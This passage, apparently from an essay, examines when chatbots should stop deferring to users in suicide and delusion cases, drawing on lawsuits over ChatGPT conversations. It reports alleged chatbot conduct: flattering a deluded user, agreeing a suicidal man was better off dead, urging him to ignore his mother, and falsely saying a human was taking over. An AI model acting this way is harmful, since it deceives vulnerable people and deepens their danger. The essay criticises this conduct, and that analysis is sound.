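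Nearly everyone who describes a plan for tonight is in danger, so a chatbot that acted on a stated plan would rarely be wrong. But it would have acted only a few hours before Shamblin died and 20 days before Adam did. A limit based on irreversible harm would have applied 53 days before Shamblin's death and about four months before Adam's, but it would also cover a great many people who only mention death, and some who never mention it. A woman of 28 who wants to be sterilised, for example, is also asking for something that is difficult to undo. Plenty of doctors have already told her that she will change her mind, and a chatbot does not need to repeat it.

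Impaired judgment is the only one of the five that is central to the soft paternalist's argument, and it is the hardest to apply. Ceccanti's case shows why a developer can't leave it out. According to his lawyers, he was an adult who stated no plan, but his beliefs had lost contact with reality, and that should have raised the alarm. His case also shows how hard impairment is to judge. Shortly before his death, a behavioural health centre took him in for evaluation and released him within hours. If trained staff who saw him in person could not justify keeping him, a chatbot should be cautious about what it infers from his messages.

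Users occasionally ask a chatbot to judge their beliefs. Allan Brooks, who survived his delusions and sued over them, asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether it was telling him the truth about his supposed mathematical discovery. When he asked whether he sounded delusional, it allegedly replied, "Not even remotely". ChatGPT could have expressed doubt without overriding his wishes, because he had asked for its judgment.

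Dependence would have shown up in all three cases in the table, and in two of them well before the end. Adam's father told senators that ChatGPT became his son's "closest companion" within a few months, as Fortune (2025) reported. Shamblin told ChatGPT that he was using AI apps from 11 in the morning until 3 at night. Hours of use are easy to count but are a poor measure of harm, since a disabled man who chats all day may be less lonely for it. A user who depends on a chatbot may also suffer if it suddenly disappears. Ceccanti's lawyers say that he had withdrawal symptoms when he stopped, and then a breakdown. Dependence is therefore a good reason to turn a user gradually towards other people, but not to shut him out.

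None of these limits seems adequate on its own, and they work better if each ends a different kind of deference. Being under 18 is enough reason for a chatbot not to defer to a user's request for a romance or for secrecy about self-harm. If a user shows signs of impaired judgment, the chatbot should stop accepting his beliefs, whether about the cosmos or his family, but still take his feelings seriously. It should not give anyone help towards irreversible harm, even for fiction, because a novelist can write a convincing death without technical instructions. If a user is dependent on the chatbot, it should not simply defer to his wish to keep talking or to any suggestion that it understands him best.

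Of the five, only a stated plan can justify breaking an adult's confidence. Even then, the first choice should be to tell someone the adult has named, as OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature now allows.

Under this division, the crime writer loses almost nothing, and the housebound man can still talk to the chatbot for company. From June onwards, Shamblin's chatbot would not have agreed that he was better off not existing or encouraged him to ignore his mother's texts. This would not have required anyone to report him or decide whether he was competent.

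### Refusing the plan and keeping the conversation

The Shamblins want a court to make ChatGPT automatically end any conversation about suicide or self-harm and report suicidal users to their emergency contacts. Ending the conversation would have prevented ChatGPT's worst replies on their son's last night, but it would also have left him alone in his car several hours before he died. The same rule would have ended his conversation on 2 June, when he first hinted at suicidal thoughts.

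A developer can have a chatbot refuse to help with a suicide plan and still keep talking to the user, but refusing practical help is not enough. ChatGPT told Carrier plainly that it would not help her die. According to Tech Justice Law, it also told her that it did not want to urge her to hang on if she did not believe things could get better. It had stopped deferring to her plan but still deferred to her despair. Her lawyers call the refusal a lie. It may have been true of practical help and still of little use to her.

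A chatbot has to recognize that a suicidal person usually wants more than one thing if it is to keep listening without deferring to the suicide plan. Shamblin intended to die, but he was also sorry to miss his brother's graduation. A listener could have said, "You want to be there when he graduates. Who could come and sit with you tonight?" That reply would have accepted his regret and contradicted nothing he had said, while putting his wish to see the graduation ahead of his wish to die.

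The chatbot does choose between the user's wishes, which a sceptic will call paternalism in disguise, but it does not have to claim that the wish to live is more authentic. It can favour that wish because acting on it leaves the other choice open. If the user waits until morning, he can still change his mind in either direction.

Chatbots have shown they can do this, but not yet reliably enough for anyone's life to depend on it. When Carrier told ChatGPT in March 2024 that she wanted to die, it encouraged her to turn to emergency help and people who cared about her. Among newer models, Claude kept asking about the user's safety in the test by Nepal and colleagues, but GPT-5.4 often failed to discourage self-harm in the test by Moore and colleagues.

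Listening can also do harm when it takes the place of human company. On the evening before Carrier died, ChatGPT gave her a crisis number and told her to reach out to someone, but ended its replies by inviting her to stay and talk. On the last day, a friend was on her way over. The friend's bus pass had expired and she offered to take a taxi, but Carrier told her not to bother and kept chatting with ChatGPT. The complaint does not say that ChatGPT knew about the visit. Still, a lonely person at night can easily settle for a patient chatbot instead of a friend's company. When a user is in danger, a chatbot should therefore keep bringing up who else could be with them, and should become less engaging once someone is there.

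When an adult has stated a plan for tonight and refuses to contact anyone, talk alone is no longer enough. ChatGPT's messages to Shamblin about a human taking over described roughly what he needed. Companies should forbid chatbots from making this claim when it is false, because a person who believes that help is coming may stop looking for it, as Enneking perhaps did. Companies could also make the claim true by having a trained counsellor join the chat. This would still intrude on an adult's privacy, but much less than the officers did when they broke down Shamblin's door in June.
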